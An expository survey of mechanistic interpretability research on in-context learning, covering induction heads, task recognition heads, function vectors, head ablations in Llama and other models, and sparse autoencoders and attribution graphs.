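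They ran a network on 512 sequences and recorded the vector on every edge. They then ablated one edge at a time, replacing its vector with its average over the sequences, and measured how much the network's predictions changed. The edges with the largest effects formed a draft circuit. To test the draft, they ablated all the edges outside it at once and then tried adding or deleting single edges.

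Ablating the remaining edges together is important because an edge can seem useless when ablated alone if another can take over its function, as the backup heads did in GPT-2. In two of the four circuits, the first pass had missed a useful connection from the second attention head to the output. Gibson and colleagues added it and deleted one unnecessary edge from each of the circuits for counting pairs and recognizing from pairs. The draft circuit for counting symbols needed no changes.

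That circuit is also the simplest. The first attention head spreads its attention evenly, so its output encodes how often each symbol has occurred. The first MLP turns this into a prediction, using almost no information about the current symbol. To recognize a table from symbols, the network computes the same average but combines it with the current symbol, and both MLPs help retrieve the stored probabilities.

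The circuit for counting pairs is a statistical induction head like the one Edelman and colleagues built by hand, except that in the trained network the information for matching symbols mostly passes through the first MLP. The hand-built version has no MLPs. Both designs give the same result, so someone who knew only that the network contained an induction head would get some of its wiring wrong. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the MLP may clean up the pairs or re-encode them.

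### The task recognition head

The circuit for recognizing tables from pairs was new, and Gibson and colleagues call it a task recognition head. It works in four steps:

1. The first attention head copies the previous symbol, so each position holds a pair.
2. The first MLP turns each pair into a vector, λ.
3. The second attention head averages these vectors over the whole sequence.
4. The second MLP combines the average with the current symbol and returns the next symbol's probabilities.

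In symbols, with ψ for the second MLP and *n* for the number of pairs so far,

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The first MLP is essential because, without it, averaging would lose the information about which symbols were paired. Suppose the vector for each pair were the sum of a vector for its first symbol and a vector for its second. Then AB and BA together would have the same total as AA and BB, since each set has one A and one B in each place, and the average could not distinguish the switching table from the repeating table. An MLP can compute a nonlinear function of each pair, such as 1 if it switches and 0 if it repeats. The average is then about 0.9 for sequences from the switching table and 0.1 for sequences from the repeating table, and the second MLP can use it to choose the right table.

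The average φ resembles the rule vector that Hendel and colleagues proposed for language models. Gibson and colleagues tested this interpretation by taking φ from a run on one sequence and inserting it into a run on a sequence from a different table. In the two-symbol example, a network could be given "B B B B B", which follows the repeating table, along with the φ from "A B A B A". If φ holds the answer itself, the network should predict B, as it did for the original sequence. If φ identifies the switching table, the network should predict A, because it would apply that table to the current symbol, B.

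In networks trained on up to 128 tables, the predictions followed the table from one sequence and the current symbol from the other. Causal abstraction requires this kind of evidence. The test was demanding because the output had to match a whole set of probabilities that neither run would have produced alone.

φ could identify the table in two ways. It could store the frequencies of the pairs, or it could store the network's estimate of which training table is in play. Gibson and colleagues trained linear probes to read each kind of information and compared the results with those from vectors that they had optimized for one purpose or the other. When *K* was small enough for the size of φ, the probes identified the table better than they could from a vector built to store frequencies. They never recovered the frequencies better than they could from a vector built to identify tables. So φ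 seems to encode the estimate, at least in the networks that memorize.

### One behaviour, two mechanisms

A task recognition head can also learn to handle new tables. When Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention head to spread its attention evenly, that head could no longer work as part of an induction head. The network still learned to count pairs, provided its vectors had about 100 numbers, as many as there are entries in a ten-by-ten table. Their standard network, whose vectors have 64 numbers, forms an induction head instead.

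Two transformers can therefore give almost the same predictions for new tables through different mechanisms. In one, a single vector summarizes the whole table, so a researcher could extract it and insert it into another run. In the other, information about the pairs stays spread over the sequence, and the last position collects only the frequencies for the current symbol. A researcher looking for a function vector that encodes the whole learned rule would find one only in the first network.

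Their outputs hardly distinguish the two networks, but their attention patterns do so easily.

### Two thresholds in the number of tables

Gibson and colleagues found that networks trained on fewer than about 94 tables go from counting symbols to recognizing tables and never form an induction head. Networks trained on more tables do form one, but it is temporary if there are fewer than about 7,000. With enough training, these networks begin to recognize their training tables, which improves their predictions for those tables and worsens their predictions for new ones. Above about 7,000 tables, the researchers expect the network to keep counting pairs indefinitely.

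The threshold at 94 appears to result from a race between circuits. Nguyen and Reddy, in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had argued that the parts of a small transformer that memorize and those that generalize develop largely independently. If the network's output is a mixture of two circuits' predictions, with weights θ and 1 − θ, training raises the weight of whichever circuit currently predicts better. It also scales the learning signal to each circuit by that circuit's weight, so the one that falls behind learns even more slowly. An induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of tables, but memorizing more tables takes longer, so the number of tables determines which circuit gets ahead.

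Gibson and colleagues tested this by separately changing how fast each circuit was learned. First they reduced by 90% the learning signal that trains the first head to look back one position, without changing what the network could compute. This delayed the induction head, and the threshold roughly doubled. In another experiment they gave the network the identity of the table that had produced each sequence, which made memorizing easier, and the threshold rose about tenfold. A theory based only on how much the network can store would not predict the first result, because the network's capacity did not change.

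Close to the threshold, the outcome also depends on chance. Among 64 networks trained with 94 tables each and different random seeds, some formed an induction head early, while others hadn't formed one after 50,000 steps. Knowing the architecture, the objective and the kind of data would not be enough to tell which mechanism a particular network had. This counts against treating an explanation of the training recipe as a substitute for an explanation of the trained network.

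The evidence for the upper threshold is weaker because 7,000 is an extrapolation. The time between the appearance of the induction head and the onset of memorization grew as *K* increased, roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(7000 - K)^2}$$

By this formula, halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the time. A separate estimate of the threshold, based on the falling share of tables that the networks memorized, was closer to 5,000.

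Gibson and colleagues attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity. In a stripped-down model they built with only the task recognition head, adding a layer to the MLP that encodes pairs made almost no difference, but removing one from the MLP that retrieves probabilities lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. A rough count also supports this explanation. Each table contains 90 independent probabilities, so 7,000 tables contain 630,000, about seven times the number of weights in the full network.

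Both thresholds depend on how the researchers encode the symbols. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) also found a transition from memorizing the training chains to estimating probabilities from the prompt. It introduced a permutation-based coding scheme that let a transformer trained on just one chain generalize. With another scheme, which assigns random codes to the symbols, training on chains of one structure carried over to chains with a different number of states. If a symbol's code changes from one sequence to the next, a memorized table is of little use, which favors learning to estimate from the prompt. The figure of 94 is therefore specific to a setup in which each symbol always has the same code.

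### Why the induction head appears suddenly

The two attention heads are of little use without each other, because the second looks for matches to the previous symbol that the first stores. Edelman and colleagues found that the learning signal for the first layer depends on how close the second is to its final weights. They also found evidence that counting single symbols slows learning to count pairs. When they changed the training data so that single-symbol counts were useless, the networks learned to count pairs faster, even when tested on the original kind of data.

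Gibson and colleagues turned this into a quantitative theory. They used the symmetry between the ten symbols to reduce the network to eight adjustable numbers, besides its preferences for certain positions. Almost all of the learning then involved β, the strength of matching in the second head, and δ, the first head's preference for the previous position. While both are small, the error barely changes, but weak regularities in the data increase both until the error suddenly falls.

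One such regularity is that a sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol it has just left. The theory implies that without this tendency, δ would grow with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. Gibson and colleagues removed the tendency by redrawing the second-to-last symbol in each sequence, and δ grew as predicted.

The theory also predicts that, for sequences of a fixed length *N*, the time the induction head takes to form grows in proportion to *N*/log *N*. This prediction held for a fuller transformer with plain gradient descent and a simple way of representing positions. It did not hold with rotary position encoding, and when the network was trained with AdamW, a more elaborate method, on predictions at every position, the time hardly depended on length. The networks whose circuits were traced used both AdamW and rotary encoding. The theory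 may still be right about why the induction head forms abruptly in those networks, but it can't predict when it will form.

### How much of the network the circuits explain

Gibson and colleagues report that networks restricted to the traced circuits "retain much of their performance", which leaves some performance unexplained. In their example networks, deleting any edge from the circuit worsened the match with the full network, and adding one hardly improved it. By the standards Wang and colleagues set for GPT-2, this is good evidence that the circuits are minimal and reasonable evidence that they are faithful. It is weaker evidence that they are complete, which is hard to establish without searching for damaging sets of parts.

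The example networks were also favourable cases. Gibson and colleagues traced the memorizing circuits in a network trained on 32 tables. When they applied the circuit for recognizing tables from pairs to networks trained on 64 and 128 tables, it performed poorly, and adding single edges helped only a little. Swapping φ still had the expected effect in these networks, so the broad account of what φ does still held, but the circuit left out connections needed to implement it.

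They associate the additional connections with networks above the first threshold. That doesn't fully fit, because 64 is below their estimate of 94, although the threshold varies between random seeds. Whatever the reason, a network with 91,000 weights and 23 edges became noticeably harder to describe when the number of tables doubled.

The explanation also doesn't cover how the MLPs work, even though the network is small. We know that the second MLP receives φ and the current symbol and returns probabilities from the right table, but not how its weights store 32 tables or find the right entry.

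Whether a short description exists depends on the strategy. A program that counts pairs needs one line, (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 10), where *n* is how many times the current symbol has been followed by any symbol and *m* is how many times it has been followed by the one whose probability is being estimated. The same line works for 1,024 training tables or a million. A program that recognizes tables has to include them, which takes 2,880 independent probabilities for 32 tables and more for every table added. The learning procedure is short in both cases, but the memorizing network also stores the tables, which can't be compressed because they are random.

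These results bear on the earlier question of whether a language model's learning procedure is a general method with a few preferences added, or mostly a collection of preferences. In these networks, more varied training data led to a general method with a shorter description. But between the two thresholds, longer training reversed this change, so varied data alone does not guarantee a general method.

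### What carries over to language models

The data in all these experiments are far simpler than text. Each symbol depends only on the one before it, and the tables are random, so they lack the shared structure of real tasks. The networks train on nothing else. Gibson and colleagues expect further stages of learning to appear with longer-range patterns and deeper networks, but they did not test language models.

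In the number prompt "3→5, 10→12, 7→", the current token is an arrow. A statistical induction head would match it to the earlier arrows and assign a probability of one half to each of the tokens that followed them, 5 and 12. It would never answer 9, because it can only return tokens that appeared in the prompt. Other parts of the model have to work out the relation between 3 and 5 and apply it to 7.

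The task recognition head is a more promising model for this prompt. A language model could encode each pair, pool the results into a vector for "add 2", and have later layers apply that vector to the 7. Gibson and colleagues propose that larger models in general work this way, with early layers gathering evidence into a pooled vector and later layers decoding it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* finds that models roughly sum a small signal from each example, which fits the pooling step.

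There is much less evidence for the remaining steps. The small networks could retrieve stored tables or, with large enough vectors, read frequencies from φ, but neither operation involves adding a constant to a number. Gibson and colleagues write that researchers have proposed that large language models retrieve representations of tasks, but that nobody has yet found the circuit that does it.

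## Interventions inside pretrained language models

Gibson and colleagues had 23 connections to test in their small networks, whereas Llama-3-8B-instruct has 1,024 attention heads. Llama also learned from ordinary text, so nobody can list in advance the strategies it might use. Researchers therefore start with a behaviour and remove or swap parts of the model until they find the ones the behaviour depends on.

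### Induction heads as the first candidate

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads, the copying heads found in small networks, play a major role in in-context learning generally, in both large and small models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. For example, if a model's average loss (which is higher when the model gives the actual token a lower probability) is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the extra context has reduced the loss by 0.4.

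In attention-only models with up to three layers, this improvement appeared during training at the same time as induction heads. Removing the heads reduced the improvement, which is causal evidence, but for large models the evidence was mostly correlational. The weights of large models with MLPs were much harder to analyse, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by testing whether they copied repeated sequences, then looked for signs that the same heads did something more general.

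Others soon tried removing parts from large models. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) did this with OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter Meta model, and compared each head's importance for particular tasks with its capacity for induction. Several early ablation studies found that models without their induction heads did worse on few-shot tasks (those demonstrated by a few examples). This seemed to confirm the original claim.

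Copying alone can't produce the 9 in the number prompt, however, so something else has to carry the rule.

### Extracting a function vector

Hendel and colleagues' task vector, the single activation that could stand in for the demonstrations, was one candidate. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that such a vector comes from a run on the demonstrations without the test query, so it has no direct knowledge of the case it will be applied to. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. Their procedure works like this for the task of naming capitals:

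1. Run the model on many prompts such as "Japan→Tokyo, Chile→Santiago, Egypt→". Record what each head outputs at the last token, and average each head's outputs over the prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers, as in "Japan→Santiago, Chile→Tokyo, Egypt→", so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of "Cairo".
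4. Repeat this for many prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the highest scores. The sum of their average outputs on the capitals prompts is the function vector for naming capitals.
5. Add this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, on a prompt with no useful examples. If the model now answers "Cairo", the vector carries the task.

In symbols, the score of head *a* on a shuffled prompt *p̃* with correct answer *y* is

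$$S(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

where *ā* is the head's average output from step 1. Averaging over prompts with different countries removes most of what is specific to any one of them and keeps what they share, namely the task and the format.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tried the procedure on 12 models. In 11 of them, adding the vector to shuffled prompts recovered most of the accuracy the model reaches with correct examples.

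The scores have no natural cutoff, so researchers choose how many heads to include. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) built its function vectors from 100 heads in each Llama model, while Yin and Steinhardt used the top 2%, or about 20 heads in a model with 1,024. A function vector can therefore show that a group of heads contains the task information without showing which of those heads the model needs.

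Todd and colleagues noticed that the highest-scoring heads attend most strongly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would. But some of them did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens. It was unclear whether these heads and induction heads were different mechanisms or the same one.

### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt tried to settle this. They tested seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every attention head a function-vector score and an induction score. For the induction score, they had the model read a sequence of 50 random tokens twice. At each repeated token, they measured how much attention the head paid to the token that had followed it the first time.

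The top 2% of heads by induction score hardly overlapped with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models the two groups had no head in common, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the top heads on one score typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. A researcher who removes the strongest induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that help carry function vectors, and cannot tell whether the loss of induction or of function vectors hurt performance.

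In their first ablations, Yin and Steinhardt ignored this problem. They replaced the outputs of between 1% and 20% of heads with averages and tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function-vector heads. Ablating induction heads or function-vector heads hurt accuracy more than ablating random heads, and ablating function-vector heads hurt it most. They then repeated the ablations, sparing any induction head that was also a top function-vector head, and vice versa.

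| Heads removed | Accuracy on few-shot tasks | Improvement from the 50th to the 500th token |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | Little change; in models above 1 billion parameters, about the same as removing random heads | Larger effect in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | Falls substantially, especially in larger models | Smaller effect, though the gap narrows in larger models |

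The two columns lead to opposite conclusions about which heads matter, and Yin and Steinhardt think this explains most of the earlier disagreement. Suppose a news article mentions someone called Kowalczyk in its first paragraph. When "Kow" appears again 400 tokens later, an induction head makes the rest of the name easy to predict. That improves the score on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, although the model hasn't learned a task from the article. Yin and Steinhardt attribute part of the disagreement to two other causes, the correlation between the two kinds of head and model size. In the smallest model, both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, so a result from small models would not have carried over to large ones.

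The scoring method favors function-vector heads in this comparison. The function-vector score measures how much a head raises the probability of correct answers in few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures where a head attends in random text. We would therefore expect heads with high function-vector scores to matter more for few-shot answers. Testing on new tasks reduces this circularity but doesn't remove it. The more informative result is that large models can lose many of their induction heads and still learn from examples about as well as they do after losing randomly chosen heads.

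Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from function-vector to induction. The researchers speculate that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a possible intermediate form, "symbolic induction heads", whose outputs can be regarded as function vectors.

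### Three heads that carry the constant

For most tasks, a function vector is a list of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. Hu and colleagues could learn more from their addition tasks because they had 30 closely related rules and could see how the vectors changed with the constant *k*. Their account of Llama-3-8B-instruct is the fullest explanation so far of a rule that a large model learns from its prompt.

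They began with a prompt that has no examples, such as "7→". To this they added a weighted sum of the outputs of all 1,024 heads,

$$v_k = \sum_h c_h\, h_k$$

where *h_k* is the average output of head *h* on 100 prompts that demonstrate "add *k*". They adjusted the coefficients *c*, each between 0 and 1, so that the model would answer *x* + *k*, with a penalty that pushed most coefficients to zero. This left 33 heads with coefficients above 0.2, while the other 991 were all below 0.01. Hu and colleagues had set aside five of the 30 constants as a test. On those, the weighted sum gave 87% accuracy, against 92% when the model saw real examples.

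Adding up the outputs of these 33 heads gave 85% accuracy over all constants, close to the model's 87% with five real examples. The 33 heads that scored highest under Todd's procedure gave only 31%. Todd's procedure scores each head by itself, whereas Hu and colleagues looked for heads that work well together. Someone with only Todd's older procedure might have concluded that no small group of heads carries the constant.

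Many of the 33 heads might carry only the format, for example that the answer should be a number. To find out which ones carry *k*, Hu and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over all 30 constants. This average still indicates the format but not the constant.

| Heads that still carried the constant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 33 | 85% |
| The 11 in layers 13 and 15 | 83% |
| The best three | 79% |
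| The best two | 61% |
| The best one | 21% |

Three heads are enough to recover about nine tenths of the accuracy the model has with real examples. Two are in layer 15 and one is in layer 13, counting from 0, near the middle of the network.

### How the heads encode "2"

Each head's output has 128 dimensions, but six directions account for 97% of the variance among the vectors for the 30 constants. When Hu and colleagues kept just those six directions in each of the three heads, accuracy fell only from 79% to 76%.

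Hu and colleagues found that the six numbers rise and fall as *k* increases, in waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50 steps. The table shows such waves for four constants, but without the shifts that the researchers had to fit, so its values only illustrate the pattern.

| Wave | "add 2" | "add 12" | "add 22" | "add 5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Period 5 | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 1 |
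| Period 10, first | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −1 |
| Period 10, second | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Period 25 | 0.88 | −0.99 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Period 50 | 0.97 | 0.06 | −0.93 | 0.81 |

The first four waves encode the units digit. Their periods divide 10, so they are identical for 2, 12 and 22. The two waves of period 10 work like the hand of a ten-hour clock, which points to 2 for "add 2". The slow waves give the rough size of the constant, so the six values together distinguish 2 from 12 and 22.

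Hu and colleagues tested this reading by changing the output of the strongest head. When they kept only its four fast waves, the units digit was usually right even where the full answer was wrong. When they removed those waves, the units digit was often wrong, and these errors accounted for almost all of the wrong answers. Removing only the wave of period 2, which distinguishes odd constants from even ones, did little harm. They suggest this is because the model can easily guess whether a constant is odd or even. The model may also not have lost that information, since the ten-hour clock contains it too.

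The code is probably not special to in-context learning. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that GPT-J, an older model, represents numbers in ordinary sums as points on a helix, which, like the code, combines repeating waves with overall size. A model that has to learn a constant from examples may well reuse the way it already represents numbers.

### From the pairs to the last arrow

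Hu and colleagues then traced where the constant comes from. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, they could calculate exactly what each token contributes at the last arrow. The largest contributions came from the answers in the examples. When every pair in the prompt had a different constant, each answer contributed its own pair's constant.

In "3→5, 10→12, 7→", the positions of the 5 and the 12 each hold a signal for 2 by layer 13. The three heads bring these signals to the last arrow and add them up, and later layers use the result to turn 7 into 9.

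This resembles the algorithm that averages the differences more than the one that copies from the nearest example. But adding clock positions doesn't always give the average of the numbers. In "3→5, 10→16, 7→", the constants are 2 and 6, and the sum of two equally strong hands at those positions points to 4, the true average. In "3→5, 10→18, 7→", they are 2 and 8, and the sum points to 0, although the average is 5. If the heads weighted both pairs equally and nothing else intervened, the code would point to an answer ending in 7, where true averaging would give 12. Hu and colleagues traced the signals on mixed prompts but not the model's answers, so checking its answers to prompts like the second would be a good test of their account.

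They also report that when one example's signal for the right constant is stronger than usual, the others tend to be weaker. For the strongest head, the ten correlations between pairs of examples add up to about −1.74 on average. If five signals each have a variance of 1, their total has a variance of 5 + 2 × (−1.74), or about 1.5, compared with 5 if they were independent. Hu and colleagues call this offsetting self-correction, but their evidence is correlational, because they did not disturb one signal to see whether the others changed.

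### How much of the addition rule this explains

The 79% figure comes from prompts without examples, where the added vector is the model's only source of information about the constant. When Hu and colleagues replaced the outputs of the three heads with averages in ordinary five-example prompts, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Removing three randomly chosen heads from the other significant ones almost never made a difference, so the three matter. But if nothing else carried the constant, the model would have to guess among 30 possibilities and would be right about 3% of the time, not 43%. Other parts of the network must also carry the constant or take over when these heads are removed, as backup heads do in GPT-2.

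A related problem appears in Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model that gets 64% of the addition prompts right when given real examples. When Hu and colleagues amplified one head's output fivefold and added it to prompts without examples, accuracy rose to 95%. This intervention is useful for improving the model, but a faithful explanation should reproduce the model's errors as well as its successes.

The account also transfers poorly to Qwen-2.5-7B. The best three heads there recover 29% accuracy, compared with 91% for real examples. Only one of the three shows the periodic waves. In the other two, the values change abruptly when the constant passes 10 and again when it passes 20. Hu and colleagues suspect that this is because Qwen tokenizes numbers digit by digit, while Llama has a single token for every number below 100.

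Even in Llama-3, we do not know how the earlier layers get from 3 and 5 to a signal for 2, or how the later layers apply that signal to 7. In related work, *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues located partial sums in four open models given problems with three numbers, but they too describe the computations connecting examples to answers as still opaque.

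Six numbers in each of three heads are enough to make a model with 8 billion parameters add 2, and the same holds for most constants up to 30. This is strong evidence that at least one rule learned in context has a short description that researchers can find and people can follow. It is weaker evidence about how the model learns the rule, because the account starts with differences that the model has already computed.

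### How examples affect one another

In Hu's account, each example mostly contributes its own piece of evidence. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested whether these separate contributions are enough for Google's Gemma-2 2B to perform five tasks: copying a word, capitalizing it, changing a present-tense verb to the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport.

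One study mapped which positions in the prompt need to receive information from which others. To cut the connection from one position to another, it replaced the information the second received from the first with what the first would have supplied in a prompt of random words. The study started with a simple design that kept only the connections from each example's input to its own answer, and from all the answers and the new query to the last token. With this design, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalization and capitals.

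The missing connections were between examples. When Bakalova and colleagues let later examples receive information from earlier ones, the model recovered at least 90% of its ten-example accuracy on every task. The same connections were enough in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. In the capitals task, the added connections carried information to later examples about the expected types, with countries as inputs and cities as outputs.

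Swapping in activations from other prompts also tested what the connections carry. The signals from the answers to the last token could come from entirely different examples of the same task without hurting accuracy, so they convey the task rather than particular words. Accuracy collapsed if the examples paired countries with the wrong capitals, such as "France→London", but in the sports task any athlete could be paired with any sport. This exception helps to explain why models sometimes tolerate wrong labels in their examples.

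One of their results bears on the nearest-example method. Replacing the examples used for the matching with others had almost no effect on accuracy in any of the five tasks. If the model attended more to examples similar to the query, the replacement should have changed which examples it attended to and affected its answers. Gao and Gao did find such matching in sentence labelling. Both findings can be right, because every correct pair in the capitals task demonstrates the same rule, whereas a labelling prompt contains several classes and the model has to find the one that fits.

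The most interesting experiment used ambiguous examples. The past tense of "put" is "put", so the pair "put→put" fits both the past-tense task and copying. Bakalova and colleagues wrote prompts in which seven of ten examples were ambiguous in this way:

| Connections left in place | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 95% |
| Each example contributes separately | 56% |
| Plus links between neighbouring examples | 68% |
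| Plus further links between examples, including some through the arrows | 90% |

Two explanations were plausible. The model might use the clear examples to interpret the ambiguous ones as past tense, or the ambiguous examples might change how it represents the clear ones. Replacing the signals from the ambiguous examples made little difference. Replacing those from the clear examples drastically reduced accuracy, even when the replacements came from a prompt with only clear examples. So the model represents "walk→walked" differently when "put→put" is in the same prompt, and its accuracy depends on that difference.

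Bakalova and colleagues swapped keys and values together, so they could not tell whether a clear example in such a prompt attracts more attention or carries different information. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* reports that clearer examples receive extra weight, which supports the first possibility.

This work is more complete than Hu's in that it covers the route from every example to the answer and keeps at least 90% of the accuracy in five tasks. However, Bakalova and colleagues describe only where information flows and did not interpret the MLPs or individual heads that transform it, so in that respect their account is less complete than Hu's. A separate study of the same model used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into labelled features, but did not keep the individual examples apart.

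### Instructions and examples

A user can also simply ask the model to add 2 to the next number. The model should give the same answer as it does from examples, but it need not get there in the same way. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of prompt on about 50 simple tasks in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*

They adapted Todd's procedure to instructions. The second step was the difficult one, because an instruction has no labels to shuffle. They tried three replacements: strings of tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability as the instruction, ordinary text from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. All three led to similar sets of heads. In the best models, adding the resulting vector to a prompt without instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

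Most of the heads that carry a task from instructions were different from those that carry one from examples. The top 20 heads of each kind had four in common in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Llama-3.2-3B. Two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average, so four is about ten times the overlap expected by chance. The scores for instructions were also lower, which suggests that the model spreads an instruction's effect over more of the network.

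Adding both the vector built from examples and the one built from instructions usually worked better than adding either alone. Adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention rather than from different information in the two vectors. The comparison of heads is better evidence for separate mechanisms. Davidson and colleagues also built each kind of vector from the other kind's heads. Accuracy fell in both directions, but the drop was usually smaller when they used instruction heads to build a vector from examples.

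They acknowledge that their method may have missed a common representation. If the difference is real, an explanation of how a model learns from pairs of numbers would not explain how it follows the sentence "add 2", even though both count as in-context learning. Monitoring which task a model is carrying out would also be harder, because the same task could be represented differently depending on how someone set it.

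### One task at a time

Even closely related tasks can appear to use different parts of a model. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied "off-by-one addition", in which the example sums have answers that are one too large, such as 2 + 2 = 5. The model has to work out the extra 1 and apply it to a new sum, which is close to learning "add 1" from number pairs. In Llama-3-8B, the paper's "function-induction heads" are in layers 23 and 26. Hu's three heads are in layers 13 and 15 of the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and none appears in the list for off-by-one addition.

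Some of this difference may come from the methods. The off-by-one study patched specific paths through the network, while Hu and colleagues optimized a sum of head outputs, and the model had gone through further training. But without a theory of which heads a new task will use, researchers have to start again with each task. Researchers who knew how Llama-3 represents "add 2" would still not have known where to look for "one more than the sum".

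Work from 2026 has begun to look for structure shared across tasks. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) patched activations in Llama-3.1 70B on tasks that included antonyms, capitals, landmarks and national parks. It identified subspaces that become more stable as the number of examples grows, and tested whether a distance-preserving transformation could carry the structure of relations from one context to another. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) extracted and patched task subspaces in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using factual relations with up to 12 examples per prompt. These studies make it more plausible that models encode many tasks in a similar form, though a model could do so and still compute each rule in a separate way.

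Averaging limits what function vectors can explain, just as it limits faithfulness scores. Hu's three heads recover 79% accuracy with the average vector for each constant, but that doesn't explain why the model gets a particular prompt wrong. Todd's procedure discards the prompts the model fails on before computing the averages, and Bakalova and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which Gemma was at least 88% accurate. We therefore know much more about successful in-context learning than about its failures.

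A small effect from an ablation doesn't prove that a part is irrelevant, because backup parts may hide its contribution. Yin and Steinhardt partly guarded against this by removing up to a fifth of the attention heads at once, but the remaining heads could still compensate. Patching can instead overstate a part's importance, because the inserted activation may change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

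The larger gap is in the kinds of learning these studies leave out. Their prompts usually contain a dozen examples or fewer, all of one simple task with a short answer. To find a function vector, a researcher needs many prompts that set the same known task, an answer she can score, and a version of the prompt with the task information removed. These are hard to identify for a conversation in which a user corrects the model three times, or for a long prompt containing a grammar book from which the model has to learn the language Kalamang. Davidson and colleagues found a workable substitute for shuffled labels when they moved from examples to instructions, so researchers can extend the method beyond its original form. To apply it to a grammar book, though, they would first have to define a single task that the book demonstrates.

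## Methods that decompose a whole model, and what they miss about context

Other methods start from the model and do not need a task defined in advance. They break the model's activations or weights into pieces that people can label, then trace how the pieces combine to produce an answer. If this worked on every prompt, it could reveal what a model had learned even from a grammar book.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

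Neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP, are hard to label because many respond to several things that seem unrelated. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a direction spread over many neurons for each concept. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network trained to find these directions.

Researchers train it on activations that they record while the model reads a large amount of text. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, describe how it works. An encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of feature strengths *z*, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation of *x*:

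$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. In the standard version, training minimizes the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and the decoder has features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activation exactly from 3 units of (1, 0) and 4 units of (0, 1), or from 5 units of (0.6, 0.8). The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Researchers then find the passages where that feature is strongest and label it with whatever those passages have in common.

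In practice the approximation is never exact. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained three standard kinds of autoencoder on activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B. The features accounted for 60% to 79% of the variance, depending on the kind of autoencoder and text, which leaves the rest without labels.

### From features to attribution graphs

A list of features shows what information is present at one place in the network, but not how the model uses it. Attribution graphs add the connections. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this approach to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. It works like this:

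1. Train transcoders, which are sparse autoencoders that take an MLP's input and predict its output. They stand in for the MLPs, with features that people can label.
2. Run the model on one prompt and record which features are active. Wherever a transcoder gets an MLP's output wrong, add the difference as an error term, so that the stand-in gives the same answer as the model.
3. Keep every attention pattern exactly as it was in that run.
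4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw the strongest connections as a graph.
5. Suppress or amplify features in the original model, to check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

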